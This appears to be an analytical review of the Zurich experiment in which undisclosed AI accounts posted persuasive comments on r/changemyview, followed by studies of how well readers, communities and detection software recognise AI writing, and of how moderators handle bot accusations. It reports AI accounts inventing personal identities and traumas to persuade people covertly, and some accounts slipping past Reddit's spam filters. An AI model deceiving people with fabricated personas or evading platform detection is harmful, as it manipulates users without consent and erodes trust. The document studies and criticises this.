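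The moderators later released an archive of the comments with Reddit's permission. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them and found that 43 percent claimed an identity in the first person, such as a nationality, a job or having survived a trauma. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience. A language model coded the comments and humans checked samples, so the percentages are approximate. Still, much of the accounts' argument rested on claims that readers could not check.

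The team started with 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, according to Ho's Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow-banned account can still post, but other members do not see what it writes. The remaining 13 averaged 10 to 15 comments a day. That figure must be for all 13 together, because the moderators put the total over four months at about 1,700 and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. The researchers called the volume negligible compared with the forum's roughly 7,000 comments a day.

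### Did the comments persuade people?

By the researchers' count, AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling the posters made little measurable difference, since the personalised and generic results are about one percentage point apart and their intervals almost coincide. The model trained on the forum's own successful comments did worst of the three. The personalised condition ranked in the 99th percentile when compared with individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in a year.

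Several choices in the analysis make the size of the advantage doubtful. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team discarded every post that its author later deleted and kept 478. People who delete a post are probably less likely to have awarded a delta on it, so excluding those posts may raise the AI success rate. The researchers did not explain in the draft whether they had treated the human comments the same way. The Decoder's totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments give a rate of 7.7 percent, still nearly three times the human baseline. This comparison is also uncertain, because the 1,783 comments include those on deleted posts and may include some that shadow bans had hidden.

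The comparison also favored the human commenters in some ways. The researchers counted only direct replies to a post, which must challenge the poster's view, and credited each with any delta awarded in the discussion that followed. They also found similar results across topics and after allowing for how quickly the comments appeared. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) adds that the analysis assumes no human commenter was using AI. If some were, and it made them more persuasive, the true gap between AI and unaided people would be larger than the one reported in the draft.

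Willison raised a more basic doubt about whether the experiment measured the effect of AI or of invented personal stories, which might win more arguments whether or not a machine writes them. The accounts could invent whatever life story suited the argument, while most human members presumably stuck to their own. No condition required the AI to argue without a persona, so the researchers could not separate the two effects.

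A delta is also a limited measure because it shows only that a poster acknowledged a good argument soon after reading it. Nobody followed up to ask whether the change of view lasted.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports the general claim that AI can out-argue people. In its four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length, which suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. The Zurich accounts usually waited a quarter of an hour before posting, and their comments had a median length of 226 words, which a person could manage. If speed and volume gave these accounts less of an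 advantage, their invented personas may have accounted for more of their persuasiveness.

Hidden persuasion has had much weaker effects in other settings. Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Participants in the experiment knew they were using a chatbot, though some did not know its aim. Posters on r/changemyview had asked for an argument, which makes their situation closer to the open conversation, but they did not know that a machine was supplying it.

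### Disclosure and its consequences

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They admitted breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. One moderator told The Atlantic that the team seemed surprised by the negative reaction. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university, asked for a public apology, and asked the researchers not to publish. They also objected that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" in its approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

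After more than a month without agreement, the moderators told their members about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He wrote that Reddit had not known about the experiment beforehand, had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands.

At first the university defended publication. Its ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. A spokesperson later told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. By the end of April the researchers had decided not to publish, and the university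 had promised stricter reviews and consultation with communities before future experiments. One of the researchers told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

The disclosure may have damaged the trust that good-faith rules depend on. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. A member who now suspects every fluent opponent is reacting to a real event, but is also more likely to suspect honest people.

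### What the silence means

The researchers reported in their draft that members of r/changemyview "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The researchers took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

The inference holds only if members who suspected AI use would have said so. On r/changemyview they had a reason to keep quiet, because the moderators interpreted Rule 3 as banning accusations of AI use and made an exception only for the post that announced the experiment.

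Suppose, using invented but plausible rates, that 5 percent of the 1,783 comments, or about 89, each made one reader suspicious, and that each of those readers had a 2 percent chance of breaking the rule and saying so. The expected number of public accusations would be 89 × 0.02, or about 1.8, and the chance of none would be 0.98^89, or about 17 percent. The researchers could therefore have seen no accusations even though readers had doubted dozens of comments.

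The silence is still some evidence that nobody noticed anything, since it would then be certain, and so about six times as likely as in the example. The strength of that evidence depends on how readily people speak out. For several rates of speaking out, the next table gives the largest number of suspicious readers for which complete silence would still have at least a 5 percent chance.

| Share of suspicious readers who say so publicly | Suspicious readers compatible with silence | As a share of 1,783 comments |
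|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 28 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 148 | 8.3% |
| 0.5% | 597 | 33% |

If half of the readers who doubted a comment said so, the researchers' reading would be sound, because hardly anyone could have noticed. If only one in 200 did, readers could have doubted a third of the comments. The experiment provides no estimate of how often doubters speak up, so silence alone cannot show whether readers noticed.

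The example also assumes that suspicion arises separately for each comment, but in practice people come to suspect an account. Jaidka and Ahmed's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts seldom posted twice in the same discussion, and a member would usually have had to meet one in several threads to see a pattern. If only 15 regular members saw a pattern, and each had a 2 percent chance of speaking publicly, there would be a 74 percent chance that none of them spoke.

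The researchers could not have known about members who suspected an account but told nobody. They also could not see private reports, or accusations that moderators removed before the researchers read the thread, and they did not explain in the draft how they had looked for concerns. The moderators could have checked for both, but they mentioned neither in their announcement. They said they learned of the experiment from the researchers, which suggests that no report had led them to it, though it remains unknown whether members sent any.

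Most readers may well have suspected nothing. The Atlantic's reporter read dozens of the comments, knowing that AI had written them, and found most "reasonable and genuine enough". Jaidka and Ahmed do describe differences from ordinary comments on the forum. About 93 percent of the AI comments contained some disagreement or correction and 75 percent cited outside sources, while earlier studies found that most human counter-arguments there made no appeal to authority. However, a reader would have to compare many comments to notice this, and the researchers have not yet compared AI and human comments from the same threads.

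Even if many members noticed the AI accounts and kept quiet, they may have done so out of politeness, uncertainty or lack of interest rather than because of Rule 3. In the earlier survey of the forum's users, fewer respondents recognised Rule 3 than any other rule, and members who didn't know about it could not have kept quiet to obey it. Moderators could still have used the rule to remove accusations those members made.

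The experiment's numbers also support the moderators' reason for the ban on public accusations. The accounts posted 10 to 15 of the forum's 7,000 daily comments, or about 0.2 percent. At the illustrative rates used earlier, with readers flagging 70 percent of AI comments and 10 percent of human ones, they would suspect around 700 human comments a day and about ten from the experiment. If 2 percent of those suspicions became public, the forum would see 14 false accusations a day and one correct accusation about every five days. Other undisclosed AI participants may have been active at the time, which would have raised the share of correct accusations, but half would have been correct only if about 875 of the daily comments were AI-written. Lifting the ban to find 13 accounts would have subjected many people to false accusations. Private reports that moderators could compare would have done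 less harm.

### What Reddit's filters caught

Reddit shadow-banned 62 percent of the accounts in the first two weeks, so member suspicion was not the only defence. Automatic spam filters seem to have caught them, because the company later wrote that it had not known about the experiment. The accounts were new and had written little by then, so the filters may have flagged them more for their behaviour than for what they wrote.

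*‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, asked why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning these accounts if it could detect them during the study. Reddit probably detected some of them as spam and missed the other 13, which lasted until the end of the study and which the researchers had to identify. Reddit told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that it had since refined its automated tools, but it gave no figures showing whether they now catch more.

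The shadow bans also slightly weaken the inference from silence, because users could not become suspicious of comments that a ban had hidden. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive includes comments from 33 accounts, so at least 20 of these must have been among the 21 that Reddit banned early. If some of the 1,783 comments were hidden, users could see fewer than the total suggests.

An operator who is willing to lose accounts can keep posting. The Zurich team lost most of its accounts and still posted well over a thousand comments. Such filters reduce the number of AI accounts that members meet, but members still can't be sure that a particular account is human.

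### What a better test would need

Neither of the two persuasion experiments from 2026 put unlabelled accounts into an existing community, so they cannot show what forum members notice or say. Meta has put AI into Facebook groups, where it made similar false claims, including that it had a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. But Meta labelled those posts as AI, as Willison points out, so members could challenge them without accusing a person of anything.

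The Zurich experiment had no comparison group of new accounts with human-written comments. With one, the researchers could have counted how often members publicly accused each kind of account, how often they privately reported each kind, and how many accusations the moderators removed. If members had reported the AI accounts much more often than the human ones but rarely accused them in public, that would be good evidence that members had noticed the AI accounts without saying so in the threads. Equal rates would suggest that members could not tell the difference. The researchers could also have surveyed members after the disclosure to learn who had been suspicious and why they had not spoken up, though hindsight might have made the answers less reliable.

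Such a trial would need the moderators' cooperation because it would rely on their records. They have helped other researchers and say they are happy to do so when asked in advance, but they object to experiments that manipulate members. OpenAI avoided manipulating members by testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This method can compare arguments, but it cannot show whether anyone in a live thread would become suspicious.

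One reader of Retraction Watch's report, who moderates other sites, proposed asking members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research in general, without telling them when or where the posts would appear. The reader borrowed the idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok and suggested it as a way to seek consent without revealing the experiment. The reader suspected that most members would refuse, but said that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking.

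## Controlled tests: can people, groups or software recognise AI writing?

The better a community's members can recognise AI writing, the more the community loses by banning accusations. The Zurich experiment did not show how well members can recognise it, because nobody knew what silent readers had thought. In a controlled test, researchers know who wrote each text and ask every participant for a verdict, so they can measure the hit rate (the share of AI texts that participants call AI) and the false-alarm rate (the share of human texts that they wrongly call AI). A high hit rate alone does not show skill, because a reader who calls every text AI will have a hit rate of 100%.

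### Individual readers

Most people do little better than chance at recognising AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, summarises the older tests. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people judged AI-written self-presentations correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time. In another test, training raised accuracy to only about 55 percent. Readers of poetry were correct 46.6 percent of the time, slightly below chance.

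*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports much the same for news. Its 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments, and their average scores for human and AI text were almost identical. They rated text from small, freely available models no differently from text by GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. After about 30 items, accuracy fell and participants increasingly called everything fake. The same may happen to moderators working through a long queue.

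People who use chatbots heavily can do far better. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge 60 non-fiction articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing flagged 57 percent of the AI articles and 52 percent of the human ones. Their mistakes included treating any neutral tone as a sign of AI. The five who often wrote or edited with chatbots flagged 93 percent of the AI articles and about 4 percent of the human ones, without training or feedback.

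These five then judged 240 more articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro and some that the researchers had altered to make detection harder. Over all 300 articles, they correctly identified an average of 87 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the human-written ones. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article.

Five people are a small sample, and the researchers had picked four of them because they resembled one who had performed very well early on. The five were paid to study each article and write a paragraph defending their verdict, which few forum members would do for a comment. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts. Accuracy also dropped suddenly for one of the five, who had caught at least 87 percent of AI articles in every earlier round but caught 17 percent when o1-pro wrote them.

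If these results hold for comments, a ban on accusations would suppress little information in a community of ordinary readers and more on a technology forum, where many members probably use chatbots every day. But it would be hard to tell which accusers to believe, because the readers who were guessing were almost as confident (4.0 out of 5) as the skilled readers (4.4).

### Live conversation

Readers might be better at recognising AI writing if they can ask questions. Researchers study this with versions of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. A judge who picks the wrong one has also mistaken a human for a machine.

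In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes to tell a human from a program. When the models were told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time. They picked GPT-4o, the baseline, 21 percent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

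Five minutes may be too short to recognise a model. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit, and only one participant misidentified the GPT-4-generation model. They concluded that claims of machines passing the Turing test were premature.

Extra time did not help judges against a newer model. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected the model to fail because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few judges, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds, but reliable detection looks unlikely.

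The judges' accuracy varied with the reasons they gave. Those who relied on language, most often by taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, were wrong more often than right. Judges who considered memories, tastes and experiences did slightly better than chance, as did those who probed for known weaknesses of language models, though this second result is less certain.

The Finnish judges had a much easier task than a forum member who asks the clarifying questions that Rule 3 of r/changemyview recommends. The judges knew that one of the two respondents was a machine, could ask anything, and saw both answers side by side. A clarifying question on a forum may still be worth asking because it keeps the discussion going, but the answer is weak evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

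### Groups that discuss a case

Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI decide together whether pictures, videos and audio clips are real. Some post items as challenges, already knowing the answer. The others discuss the item, and anyone who calls it AI must explain why. After 12 hours, a bot publishes the community's leaning, along with the answer if the poster has supplied it.

Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the community's leaning with the correct answer for 285 challenges and found that the community was right on 72.3 percent. It caught 95 of 119 AI items (80 percent) and wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real ones (33 percent). Calling every item real would have been right 58 percent of the time. People presumably choose challenges that they expect to fool others, so ordinary items may be easier to judge.

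Over the year of the study, the odds that the community would flag a real item as fake rose by about 16 percent a month. The share of fakes it flagged seems to have risen too, and its overall accuracy did not reliably change. Elmas interprets this as growing suspicion of everything. Moderators who ban accusations fear such suspicion, although a community devoted to spotting fakes may be more prone to it than a general forum.

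The study covers media, not text, so its percentages don't apply to comments. A generated picture may contain an impossible shadow or a malformed hand that anyone can point to, and a real one can sometimes be traced to the photographer. Most comments provide neither kind of evidence about whether a person or an AI wrote them.

The effect of discussing reasons may carry over. Elmas considers tracing an item to its source highly diagnostic. Only 4 percent of individual comments tried to do this, but this kind of evidence was 4.3 times as common in the bot's summaries of the discussions, so discussion seems to have brought good evidence forward. However, members read each other's verdicts before giving their own, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

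Instead of discussing, people can judge alone and then vote, as the five skilled readers in the article study did. Voting works only if the voters have some skill. A majority vote of five independent readers with the less experienced group's error rates would have caught about 62 percent of AI articles and wrongly flagged about 53 percent of human ones. No study has yet compared voting with discussion for forum comments.

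### Detection software on long text

The best software now makes very few mistakes on text of several hundred words. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents, averaging about 750 words, from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict, also caught 97 percent and flagged one human text.

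One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but other tests also found few false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 control-period web pages that the study treats as human-written. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4 percent. All three caught nearly all ordinary AI text from that year's models but missed 10 to 18 percent in a harder condition.

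General-purpose models have only recently become good at recognising AI writing. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 75 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, 94 percent. A member who accuses someone of posting AI writing now has quite good evidence if a leading model has classified a long text as AI-written, whereas a chatbot's answer in 2024 was almost no evidence.

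### Short and edited comments

Forum comments are usually much shorter than these documents. In the closest test of commercial detectors, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including Amazon reviews of about 80 words, and had four 2025 models write matching versions. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would score 0.5. On reviews, Pangram scored at least 0.998 and GPTZero at least 0.96.

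According to Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, an article about the study, Pangram missed 2 to 4 percent of AI text, GPTZero up to 2 percent, and Originality.ai 10 to 40 percent. The three commercial tools rarely flagged human text as AI-written, but all were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why length matters so much. Many detectors give each token, a word or part of a word, a score and then average the scores. The average of a few tokens varies more than the average of many, so more human texts stray over a fixed threshold by chance. If a threshold gives 1 percent false alarms at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and human text has the same average score at every length, then the false-alarm rate at n tokens is

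1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n/200)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The rate is 5 percent at 100 tokens and 12 percent at 50.

Real detectors followed the formula only when its assumption held. A threshold intended to give Binoculars, a free detector, 5 percent false alarms at 200 tokens produced 29 percent at 10 tokens. With a simpler detector, scores for human writing fell as texts got shorter, so the same procedure produced 1 percent false alarms but missed more AI text. Moderators therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on essays applies to two-line comments.

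Janga and Zhan then set a separate threshold for each passage length. With false alarms held near 5 percent, Binoculars caught 11 percent of AI passages at 10 tokens, 22 percent at 50 and 59 percent at 200. They recommend that software sometimes give no verdict on short text. Their AI passages came from two small models, and they tested no commercial detector, so their percentages do not show the best detection available for short text.

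Detectors also have difficulty with Reddit comments. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that developers usually train them on news or essays, that detectors trained this way do worse on conversation, and that nobody seemed to have a large labelled set of Reddit text to train on. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, measured the difference by having four language models write posts and replies to match 300 real posts from before ChatGPT.

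Two free detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on posts. On comments, Fast-DetectGPT fell to between 0.55 and 0.79, and Binoculars to between 0.70 and 0.94. Text from GLM-5.2, the newest of the four models, was the hardest to detect. Ibrahim and Zaki had to exclude comments under 200 characters before scoring, which left fewer than half of the comments in advice communities and about a quarter in hobby communities.

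Commercial detectors would probably do better, but volunteers would have to pay for them. At Pangram's standard price of five cents per 100 words, checking the roughly 7,000 daily comments on r/changemyview would cost about $350 a day if they averaged 100 words. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, checking every comment would also wrongly flag about 70 a day. Checking only reported comments would cost much less and produce fewer false alarms.

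Tests of AI detection have to settle whether human text edited by a model counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues counted all such text, even when the model had changed only a few words. The best general-purpose models recognised 77 to 81 percent of these texts. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold, so the researchers did not score Pangram on them. A forum that permits grammar help would want its software to ignore such texts, while Hacker News, which bars AI-edited comments, would want to find them.

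Stricter detector settings also wrongly flag more human writers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both tools rarely labelled these essays "AI". Also counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised its false-alarm rate roughly tenfold. A moderator enforcing a ban on AI editing would depend on these less reliable labels.

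### Who gets wrongly flagged

A detector can have a low average false-alarm rate but a higher rate for some writers. Autistic people, including a professor whose emails drew an accusation, have reported that others mistake their writing for AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector. It flagged 1.9 percent of posts from autism communities and 1.5 percent of posts from general ones. After the researchers cut the posts to the same length, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent.

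The difference is statistically reliable but small, at four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The researchers inferred who was autistic from where people posted, so each group probably includes some people who belong in the other. Some posts were recent enough for AI to have written them. OpenAI built the detector in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, and moderators would have little reason to use it now. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief on the study by Jabarian and Imas, reports that a detector of this type wrongly flagged about 30 to 78 percent of human text.

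The result justifies testing current detectors on autistic writers, but it does not establish that those detectors are biased. It also concerns software, not human readers. If human readers are more likely to mistake autistic people for machines, as the anecdotes suggest, an accusation ban protects autistic people from accusations that a better detector would not prevent.

The best-known finding about bias is that detectors can mistake non-native English writers' work for AI. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which seven detectors labelled many English-test essays by Chinese students as AI but rarely misjudged native speakers' writing. One detector flagged nearly 98 percent of the students' essays. The usual explanation is that those detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use simpler,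 more common words.

Some detectors still mistake non-native writers' work for AI text, while others rarely do. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing service. Four older statistical methods flagged nearly all the manuscripts from before ChatGPT as AI-written, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25 percent, and Binoculars flagged almost none. Professional editing by native speakers raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 32 percent but lowered another detector's from 17 to 8 percent. Style therefore affects the verdict even when the author and content stay the same, but the direction varies by detector.

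Park and colleagues did not include native writers, so they did not measure the gap between native and non-native writers. They also did not test how much AI text the more lenient detectors would miss. The manuscripts had a median length of 950 words, and bias may be worse in shorter text. According to Chambers and Kelley, the detection company Turnitin found a difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Most forum comments are shorter than that.

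The claim that detectors in general flag non-native writers is therefore out of date, but a moderator who uses a free tool without checking it may still flag them wrongly. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, resetting the threshold on a sample of local human writing cut false flags from 76 to 8 per 1,000 passages. A forum could reset its threshold in a similar way using comments from before 2022, although it would need enough of them from the members most at risk of being falsely flagged. Detectors also give non-English communities less protection from AI accounts. In the study of web pages, Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of non-English AI text.

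### One comment or a whole account

The tests used different material, so the rates below are not a ranking, but they show how much the results vary with the judge and the length of the text.

| Judge | Material | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader who seldom uses chatbots for writing | Articles | 57% | 52% |
| One heavy chatbot user | Articles | 93% | 4% |
| Majority of five heavy users | Articles | 99% | 0% |
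| r/RealOrAI, after discussion | Mostly images and video | 80% | 33% |
| Binoculars | Passages of 50 tokens | 22% | 5% |
| Binoculars | Passages of 200 tokens | 59% | 7% |
| Pangram 4.1 | Documents averaging 751 words | 97% | 0% |

Groups and software recognise AI writing better than an ordinary reader mainly when the group has skilled members or there is plenty of text to judge. A single short comment usually provides too little text, but an account that has posted for weeks provides enough. Janga and Zhan estimate that the simplest detector they tested would need about 1,100 tokens, or about 22 comments of 50 tokens each, to catch 80 percent of AI text with 5 percent false alarms. The Zurich accounts' comments had a median length of 226 words, so the accounts produced more than 1,100 tokens in a few days.

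This calculation understates the risk of mistaking honest members for AI. Chance variation averages out over many comments, but a person whose natural style resembles AI writing will show that resemblance in all of them, so a longer history will only raise the software's confidence in the wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that one author, human or machine, wrote everything, whereas a member who sometimes pastes in a chatbot's reply would produce a mixture. Evidence that doesn't depend on style, such as posting times or contradictory life stories, would help with both problems, and moderators can see more of it than someone reading a single thread.

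Using powerful models to examine members' writing also threatens members' anonymity. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments and asked who had written them. It named the correct username for 31 percent of recent comments, and for 69 percent of those by very active users. In communities of abuse survivors or people discussing an illness, losing anonymity could do more harm than an undetected AI account. Moderators who send comments to such a model should at least know that it may identify the writer.

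Many of these results are already old. The studies of heavy chatbot users and five-minute conversations used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the news study included GPT-4o. Newer models may be harder for people to recognise, but people have also had more practice, so it is unclear whether the figures have risen or fallen. The evidence on long text is the most current and covers leading models from late 2026. Researchers have not yet tested heavy chatbot users on ordinary forum comments by people and current models, which would most directly measure what an accusation ban keeps out of a thread.

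## Records and interviews: how accusations are made and how moderators handle them

People online accuse each other when they choose to, often in the middle of an argument, whereas participants in a controlled test give a verdict because researchers ask for one. The accuracy of online accusations therefore depends on the accusers' motives as well as their skill.

### Nine million bot accusations on Twitter

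Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, searched Twitter for English-language replies from April 2007 to December 2022 that contained the word "bot", and found 22.3 million. They labelled 2,000 replies by hand and trained a language model on the labels to separate accusations from remarks such as "I am a bot". The model classified 9.07 million of the replies as accusations, and its precision in a test was about 94 percent.

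People began to use "bot" differently around 2017. Before then, about 17 percent of the replies containing the word accused someone, and afterwards about 46 percent did. The researchers also identified the words that appeared in contexts most like those of "bot" each year. Up to 2016 these included "software", "script" and "database". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot", "moron" and "paid", and from 2018 also "shill" and "russian".

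Early accusations mostly concerned behaviour that looked automatic, such as posting the same greeting repeatedly, or a company account answering every complaint with one stock sentence. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about politics, including elections and vaccines. In most of the other seven, people who had been called bots were making the same accusation in return. In a sample of 2,670 pairs of American users, the accuser and the accused were usually on opposite political sides, most often with the accuser on the left. Accusing replies became much more abusive from 2015, while ordinary replies on Twitter did not.

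The researchers conclude that "bot" had become mainly a way to dehumanize an opponent. Of all the records, this one best supports banning bot accusations. Its millions of cases from a different site back up dang's complaint that Hacker News members apply the label to people whose views they dislike. A forum that bans members from calling each other bots in political arguments will mostly be removing insults.

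The study also tested whether several accusers are more reliable than one. It used Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account looks, to score 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots. Accounts accused before 2017 tended to score high, and those with more than three accusers mostly scored between 0.6 and 1. Average scores then fell sharply. From 2017 the correlation between score and number of accusers was only 0.08, so having more accusers indicated almost nothing about how automated an account looked. This would be expected if people were reacting to the same unpopular opinion.

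These comparisons leave out many accounts because, in about 37 percent of the direct accusations, the original tweet or its author had disappeared by the time the researchers collected the data. Twitter removes bots, so the missing accounts probably include many that the accusers had identified correctly. Botometer also makes mistakes, and the researchers did not use it to count bots. Their study therefore gives no figure for how many accusations were false. There is much stronger evidence that people changed what they meant by "bot".

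### From "bot" to "AI wrote this"

The Twitter data end a month after ChatGPT's release, so few of the accusations can have been about AI writing as people now understand it. Later studies of Reddit have measured how much AI text it contains and how its communities regulate it. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, has published figures on suspensions. These sources do not measure how often members accuse each other of using AI, or how often the accusations are correct.

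There are reasons to expect the accusation "AI wrote this" to differ from the older accusation of being a bot. It is about a text rather than an account, and the accuser can point to the passage. It may also fall on different people. The inexperienced readers that Russell and colleagues studied took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, so a careful, formal writer may be accused without having said anything controversial.

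Hostility probably still plays a part, since participants in the study by Yan and colleagues tended to use words such as "disagree" when they thought a teammate was an AI. But the Twitter study supports banning "you're a bot" more strongly than it supports banning every question about who wrote a comment.

### How much AI text Reddit holds

How often such suspicions are wrong depends partly on how common AI text is. *Machines in the Crowd?* draws on 38 million comments posted in 51 large subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024. The researchers kept the 9 million that were at least 250 tokens long, because detectors do badly on short text, and ran the free detector Fast-DetectGPT on them. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave it at least a 99 percent probability of being so.

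The table gives the highest monthly share in each type of community. The last column uses the earlier illustrative rates, in which readers flag 70 percent of AI comments and 10 percent of human ones.

| Type of community | Subreddit and month of the peak | AI share of long comments | Suspicions that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | r/teenagers, February 2023 | 8.5% | 39% |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 | 7.7% | 37% |
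| Information seeking | r/askscience, July 2023 | 6.3% | 32% |
| Casual chat | r/funny, May 2023 | 3.1% | 18% |
| Discussion | r/politics, September 2023 | 1.3% | 8% |

By these figures, most suspicions would have been wrong even in the worst months. Discussion communities, which include r/changemyview, had the least AI text, which the researchers attributed to people wanting to argue for their own views. Such communities would have lost little information by banning accusations in those years.

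The true shares could be higher. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 99 to 95 percent, their estimate of AI text doubled. Doubling the figures in the table would put the top three communities above one AI comment in eight, the share at which half of the suspicions would be correct.

They could also be lower, because some of the flagged comments may be human. The detector flagged text in r/teenagers as AI-generated months before ChatGPT existed. The researchers read some of it, saw repetitive text without punctuation, and attributed it to primitive text generators. Teenagers also write like that without help, so the highest figure in the table may partly reflect false positives. The data are also two years old and don't cover the three-quarters of comments that were too short to test.

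A small group of users, about 2 percent of active users at the peak, posted all the text detected as AI-written. On average, between 10 and 40 percent of their comments looked AI-written, depending on the month. Many were presumably people who sometimes pasted in a chatbot's reply, so it would have been wrong to call them bots even though some of their comments were AI-written. A report that cites particular comments would give a moderator a better chance of telling these users from bots.

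### A warm tone and a rule against rudeness

The same researchers used software to rate the social content of each comment. In most types of community, AI comments expressed more admiration and emotional support than human ones. In discussion communities, human comments contained more conflict, more support for like-minded people and more talk of shared identity. AI comments there tended to convey facts and appreciation of the other person.

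Moderators spend much of their time on rudeness, and under civility rules it is the usual reason to report a comment. Polite AI text will seldom break these rules. A member who loses patience and calls its author a machine does break them, so a moderator who judges by tone alone will remove the human's comment and leave the AI's. Politeness is still worth requiring, but it isn't evidence that the author is human.

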